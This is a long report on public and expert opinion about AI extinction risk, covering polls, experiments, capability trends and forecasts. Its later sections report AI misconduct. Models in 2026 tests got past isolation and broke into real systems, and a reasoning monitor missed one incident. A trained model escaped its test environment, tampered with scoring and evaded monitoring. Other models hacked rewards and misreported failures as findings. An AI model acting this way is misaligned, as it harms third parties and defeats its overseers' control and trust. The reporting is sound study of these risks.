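GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of surveys from several countries, concludes that the British public, like the American, may be more concerned than optimistic about AI. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that in Britain, too, people's positions on the left–right scale affected how they saw the benefits and disadvantages of particular uses. Neither finding is about extinction, but Cave and colleagues asked British respondents a more closely related question, about computers becoming more powerful than people. More respondents were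 concerned about this than thought it likely.

### How the wording changes the answer

The gap between worry and expectation in that British survey shows why "concern" is hard to interpret. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance may still be very concerned because the outcome would be so bad. Someone else may answer "somewhat concerned" because extinction sounds like something people should be concerned about. Pollsters who want to know what people expect have to ask how likely they think extinction is.

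In a YouGov poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 67% for a world war and 25% for an alien invasion. Some respondents apparently call almost any named catastrophe "somewhat likely", so the 44% probably includes many people who had given AI little thought.

Most of these easy answers disappear when people have to choose. When YouGov let respondents pick up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 2% chose aliens and 16% chose robots or AI. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids all ranked ahead of AI. The poll predates the alarm of September 2026, so the share choosing AI may well be higher now.

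The level of fear also depends on the period a question covers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults and adjusted the results to represent the population. It estimated that 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In the same month, 46% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race. That is far more than 9%, so most of them can't have been expecting it to happen soon.

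Another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41% said they were concerned. More people were concerned about harms they had already encountered, with 84% concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

Questions about policy are even more sensitive to the alternatives on offer. The AI Policy Institute gave likely voters three pairs of options:

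| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Among likely voters, 63% support a ban when the alternative is no rules, but only 21% do when the alternative is standards. At least 42% would therefore choose a ban over no rules but not over standards. Campaigners on either side could truthfully cite a figure that favors their position. The proposed ban would last only until research proved more powerful systems safe.

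People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Quinnipiac offered a similar policy, stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, but respondents could also choose slowing down, and only 30% chose stopping. The two questions cover different systems, so the comparison is rough. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents give up little by choosing care, and fewer than half chose an actual pause when Politico offered one.

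The way a survey describes superintelligence can affect people's answers. Before answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, respondents read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks and that companies intended to build it. They also read that critics warned of "extreme risks" and proponents expected enormous benefits. 30% then said that nobody should ever develop such AI, but respondents who had never thought about superintelligence were reacting to what they had just read.

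Some of the respondents' other answers suggest confusion. Two-thirds called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23% called it a bad reason. Few people can see extinction as a reason to develop the technology, so some respondents probably misread the negative in the question. The three most popular approaches to developing advanced AI were heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and regulation like that of software. The last is much lighter than the other two, which means many people must have supported conflicting approaches.

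These results suggest that the fear is modest. Most Americans are at least somewhat concerned, but only a sizable minority consider the danger large. In the Politico poll, 37% called the risk of destruction significant or almost certain.

### How the fear has changed since 2023

Fear of extinction has not risen steadily. YouGov (2023) asked the same question in April and November and found 46% concerned the first time and 43% the second. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% were concerned in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, which asked almost the same question. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov figure of 37% for March 2025. AI systems became much more capable during those two years, so better AI does not necessarily frighten more people.

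The fear then returned, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, which may have kept his supporters from becoming more worried, but no poll cited here tests that explanation.

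Broader opinion of AI took a similar path. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The figure was 53% at the end of September, after weeks of warnings about rogue AI. The warnings evidently did not make people think worse of AI in everyday life, though they may have changed what people expected from future systems.

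The public expects surprisingly little progress in AI over the next decade. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how well AI does various jobs compared with professionals, and how well it would do them in ten years. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than people and 28% thought it would be in a decade. For running a business, the figures were 12% and 14%. Yet 49% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. They had just read that companies were building it and that it might follow expert-level AI within weeks, which probably explains much of the difference. Many people who fear superintelligence seem to have no forecast of how it would come about.

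### Who is afraid

The partisan gap depends on the question. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of those who had voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The gap nearly disappeared when the AI Policy Institute asked about rules, with 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanting companies to prove they had control before building smarter-than-human AI. Clearer Thinking scored concern about 16 AI problems and found that politics had no significant effect on the overall score. The demographic traits in its model together explained only 8% of the variation between people.

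Polls conflict on whether concern rises or falls with age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. AP-NORC found the reverse, with more worry among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, also found more concern among the young, with 47% of those under 30 expecting AI's effect on the country to be negative, against 30% of those 65 and older. The surveys differ in both their questions and their samples. AP-NORC and Annenberg used randomly selected panels, while the AI Policy Institute used web panels that anybody can join, so the first two are better evidence about young people in general. Young people's views matter for the supply of researchers because most researchers choose their field before they are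 30.

In several polls, people who know more about AI are more afraid of it. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. The Future of Life Institute's survey tested knowledge with a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the quiz treated the claims that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown as correct. Anyone who believed AI was dangerous in these ways scored higher, so some of the link comes from how the survey measured knowledge.

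Attitudes differed among people who work in the industry. In the same survey, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of technology workers. But a sample of 2,000 adults contains few AI workers, and some of them may work far from research, so the 52% figure shows little about attitudes at frontier labs.

### Experiments on what changes people's minds

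Polls can show who is afraid, but researchers need experiments to find out what makes people afraid. One experiment tested the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from harms AI is causing now, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. If attention is limited, a dramatic future danger might crowd out less dramatic present ones.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms.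 Participants worried more about immediate harms regardless of which headlines they had read.

Participants were randomly assigned headlines to read, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the headlines. This makes the study much stronger evidence than a poll that finds both kinds of worry in the same people. But it answers the objection only for the public. Critics also worry about journalists, funders and legislators, who have limited time and money, whereas a survey respondent can be "very concerned" about every risk listed. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of reading about doom for months.

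In a second study, people heard the argument at much greater length. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded.

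About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The mean answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The median moved more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, because people could answer only in broad ranges, so a small shift in the middle of the group could move the median by 20 points.

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares compare two explanations. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, the probability of this particular sequence would be 0.5³⁵. If each had a 29/35 chance of being up, it would be (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, about 3,700 times larger, so chance is a poor explanation. But we can't tell from this ratio whether people were persuaded or being polite, since those who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree, even in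 an anonymous survey. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

Newcomers to the argument changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. Two people are far too few to show that experts find the argument unconvincing, but people who already know an argument have less reason to change their estimate when they hear it again.

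The audience was also unusual before Soares began. They had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The students closest to research careers may therefore be less alarmed than the public, though neither survey tracked what jobs respondents later took.

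### Whether fear changes what people do

Many people who say they are afraid of AI use it. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 80% were concerned about AI, while 51% had used it to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. The share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. In YouGov's nine-threat poll, frequent users were more worried than others, with 63% concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

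Annenberg seems to have found the opposite, but it asked a different question. Only 29% of its heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54% of non-users. A person can find today's systems useful, expect the next decade to go fairly well, and still think a much more powerful system could be a disaster. Frequent use may even make that danger easier to believe, because users see how much AI can do.

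Using AI is therefore a poor test of whether someone's fear of it is sincere. A person who gives up a chatbot loses a convenient tool and does almost nothing to delay superintelligence, just as someone worried about climate change may still drive to work. People's fear could be clearer from what they do together, such as voting or opposing a building project. But feeling powerless can discourage that too. Theusch, the truck driver, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

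Annenberg's survey shows the sharpest change in any of these polls, in attitudes to data centres, the large computing sites that AI depends on. The share of respondents who opposed new ones in their own area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Most respondents were the same people both times, so a change in who answered can't explain much of the rise. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed over the same months.

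That makes fear of superintelligence an unlikely cause, and people give other reasons for their opposition. When Quinnipiac offered opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac did not offer the danger of AI itself as a reason, but it may matter to some opponents. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. That alternative also included worker retraining, so the 19-point drop cannot be attributed to fear of superintelligence alone.

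## How the feared outcomes compare with what AI can do in late 2026

For people to lose control of AI permanently, AI would probably have to outperform experts at most kinds of intellectual work and take over enough AI research to improve faster than people can follow. It would also have to act against its instructions and gain power that nobody could take back. As of December 2026, AI outperforms experts in some fields, including much of mathematics, and it is speeding up research in at least one frontier lab. AI agents have broken into real computer systems without permission, but no AI system is known to have gained lasting power over people.

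### Ability beyond experts

In spring 2026 only about a quarter of the Americans YouGov polled thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research. They underestimated its ability in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose top level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 and helped solve long-open problems. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) counts an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among the year's breakthroughs. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Solving open problems is better evidence of ability than test scores, because a model can't have memorised the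 answers.

But superintelligence would have to be superhuman at nearly all intellectual tasks, and mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. Most office work has no set of correct answers, but a computer can often check the answer to a maths problem, so a model can practise on huge numbers of them and learn from its mistakes.

The research group Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing,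 then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself.

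An AI that scores 82% can't necessarily do 82% of the job. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the rest, its work is fully acceptable only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per requirement, that rises to 82%. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a model that always needs checking into one that an employer can leave unsupervised. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

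AI has made similar progress on freelance work, starting from a lower level. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began and on 15.8% later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The later result is from Claude Fable 5, which is older than the models Epoch tested.

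Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that it is brilliant at some things and poor at others. AI systems can be uneven even across technical skills. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A jagged system is not a superintelligence, but it could still be dangerous if it were superhuman at something harmful, such as breaking into computers, or good enough at AI research to fix its own weaknesses.

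### AI doing AI research

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes, since a programmer who dictates every line to a machine may save little time.

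METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR measured this with an internal version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

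Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI R&D are very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

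If the doubling is real, it implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons that progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If computing power contributes *h* to the yearly growth rate and better methods contribute *s*, then doubling the total while *h* stays the same requires methods to contribute 2(*h* + *s*) − *h* = 2*s* + *h*, which is 2 + *h*/*s* times as much as before. If *h* is between half of *s* and all of it, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

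Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With the same computers, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times as much labour.

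Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 3 to 5.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's earlier, mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early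 warning threshold.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that using AI to speed up AI research will lead to superintelligence. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at, while people, organisations and AI's weak intuition and creativity slow the rest. He also thinks researchers at frontier labs overestimate the returns because their past bets on AI did so well. METR, by contrast, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

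The dispute is about whether the speed-up will keep growing. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, each calendar year brings two years' worth of progress, which is fast but leaves time to react. If the pace instead doubles again after every year's worth of progress at the old rate, growth is hyperbolic. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many such steps fit into twelve months, which is why Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell which path Anthropic is on.

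### Forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate immediately changed some prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating" AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and is close to superintelligence. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

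They derived from METR's findings that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
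| Extend the growth in employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each improvement in AI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on much the same data, nearly all of it about Anthropic. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, several of these dates would all be later. The group published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, and it warned that its modelling might contain errors.

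Its forecasts have also moved a lot. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, still gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

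In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised this to about 75%, which means the forecast was about a third too fast. That is still fairly accurate for a technology that many people thought would take generations.

The Royal Society's 2018 report on portrayals of AI is among the forecasts that put such systems decades or even centuries away. Eight years later nobody has built a superintelligence, so "decades" could still be right. "Centuries" looks very hard to defend now that AI solves open problems in mathematics and does a growing share of AI research. I. J. Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before 2000 was too early, and the forecasts for 2027 could be too. But policymakers and researchers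 who planned on having a century would have made a much more dangerous mistake than those who prepared too early.

### Systems acting against instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a cybersecurity test, its models had got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model had taken actions they had not authorised.

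Anthropic had found a fourth case by the time it published a detailed assessment in September. In all four, an outside company had built exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and attacked real organisations.

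Anthropic first described these cases as mainly operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet they saw was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had seen a lot of evidence that its surroundings were real, but kept interpreting it in whatever way let the attack continue. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of this evidence without the preceding context.

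The researchers also reran the model from chosen points in the incident and edited what it saw. When hints that the setting was real were clearer, the model mentioned possible harm more often in its reasoning but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so 30% may overstate how often they would act this way in the real world.

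Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. One model stopped as soon as it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. This behavior is closer to Bostrom's argument about badly specified goals and does not resemble Skynet. The models single-mindedly pursued a task that people had given them, at the expense of people the task did not mention.

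Many security specialists see these events as a familiar kind of problem. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, who says the known cases have generally been "security incidents". If the immediate danger is software accessing systems it should not, better isolation and monitoring may be the easiest place to start. Dinaburg makes no predictions and concedes that alignment looks much harder than security.

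Anthropic's evidence largely supports this for the cases so far. It thinks that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four of its incidents, and its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. After the incidents, Anthropic paused some tests, strengthened the isolation and told outside testers to state explicitly what a model may and may not do (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

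Hall points out that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who need sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, argues that ten thousand agents working together would eventually find a way through. None of the incidents Anthropic examined involved such a group, so her argument concerns possible future attacks. Monitoring has a more immediate weakness. Anthropic tested a different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the attack as simulated. Ordinary security therefore seems a good defence against the incidents of 2026, but it becomes less reliable if more capable models can mislead the software that monitors them.

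### Lasting power over people

Jacob Coxon predicted in his resignation message that AI systems would soon "acquire real power and resources", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In the incidents, AI agents gained access to other people's computers and data for a matter of hours and used it for the exercise they had been set. No AI system is known to have the kind of power people fear, which would require it to keep running and keep control of money, machines or institutions while people who knew about it tried to stop it.

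A lack of evidence would be less reassuring if a takeover could happen unnoticed. Anthropic's first search missed one incident. In a later search of about 481 million records, Anthropic relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Such a search would be most likely to miss a system skilled at hiding its plans. But lasting power is much harder to hide than a plan, because someone else loses whatever the system gains.

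People can also give AI power without any attack. When Claude leads a quarter of a company's research, the company has handed over some decisions that its employees used to make, though it can still take them back. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair them, and in the summer it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A company would lose far more from such a pause if it and its competitors depended entirely on AI for their research.

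### Do stories about rebellious AI teach models to rebel?

Language models learn from text that includes decades of fiction and commentary about machines that deceive people and refuse to be shut down. Some researchers suspect that this teaches models to behave the same way, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. If they are right, public fear of AI has made AI slightly more dangerous. Models learn to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so a model in a situation that resembles a story about a scheming AI may scheme because that fits the story, even if the model doesn't want anything.

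Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an early demonstration that models can act on descriptions of themselves in their training data. Researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent made Pangolin. When they then told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

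In early 2025 Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They generated two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, one describing Claude as prone to cheating and the other describing it as avoiding cheating. Models trained further on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and sometimes tampered with the tests meant to check their code. Ordinary training in helpful and honest behaviour removed the most severe of these behaviours. The experiment shows that descriptions alone can change behaviour, but training on a concentrated set of documents about one model is very different from training on a few novels among trillions of words.

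For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and varied how much of the training text discussed AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned behaviour more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. The models were far smaller than frontier models, and the added documents were synthetic. Models may also behave differently during long tasks than they do in test questions.

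Evidence from commercial models suggests that they pick up misbehaviour more from research papers than from novels. During training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the character of a deceptive AI from published transcripts of Anthropic's experiments, and the company had to train this out. Alexander Turner, who studies the hypothesis at Google DeepMind, notes that the misbehaviour researchers now see closely matches what safety writers had predicted online. The models may have learned it from those writers, but the predictions may also simply have been right, or researchers may be finding only the behaviour they look for. Turner calls the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real.

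Faulty training tasks are a rival explanation with stronger evidence. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, interfered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. It had misbehaved less before this training. Both versions were presumably trained on the same stories, so the stories alone cannot explain the difference. They could still influence what form the misbehaviour takes once training has rewarded cheating, which the experiment was not designed to test.

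Companies could remove stories and papers about dangerous AI from the training text, or label them as bad examples. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic material, whereas a model can generalise from labelled examples to similar stories that nobody labelled. Filtering could have the added benefit of removing published accounts of how researchers catch misbehaving models. The *AI 2027* team has suggested adding a million stories about AI systems that cooperate with people. One organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore this with a publishing house for AI fiction.

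## What AI researchers believe about the danger

AI researchers have disagreed about the danger for more than fifty years. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. Among other things, he asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, about half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In a large survey in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster was 5%, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

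### Surveys from 2012 to 2016

The oldest surveys predate today's language models, but they show how much the result depends on who answers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that somebody would build AI able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, and 13% to one that was bad on balance.

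| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. The two groups at the bottom of the table, who mostly do technical work, average about 7%. Including the conference groups therefore more than doubled the headline figure.

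Some people who thought the subject foolish refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, would not answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to be conclusive, and the comparison covered only predicted dates.

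*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports on a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI was 5%. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

### The Etzioni exchange

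In the same year, researchers argued in public over what such surveys show. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a professional association send one question to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and important work in the field. The question quoted one of Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that none of the 80 who replied chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

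Etzioni published these figures in *MIT Technology Review* under a subtitle claiming that few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat to humanity. He considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about the danger of superintelligence from a question about when it would arrive. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, yet he was one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence. People can worry about a disaster they expect in forty years, as many do about climate change. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that the same data would support the headline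 that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Müller and Bostrom did ask about harm, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered them saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, because Etzioni's question could not show how dangerous the fellows thought AI was. But their figure sounds more alarming than it is. It comes from only 29 people, and it combines outcomes that are bad on balance with existential catastrophe, which those people gave an average probability of 8%.

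Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and left the remaining disagreements to be resolved over time. In a later article he proposed warning signs that AGI was near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's summary, lists fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, AI that formulates its own learning problems and limited versions of the Turing test. The fellows he surveyed were right not to predict superintelligence within ten years, since that period ended in March 2026 without it. The 10-to-25-year period that a few of them chose ends in 2041.

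### The 2023 survey

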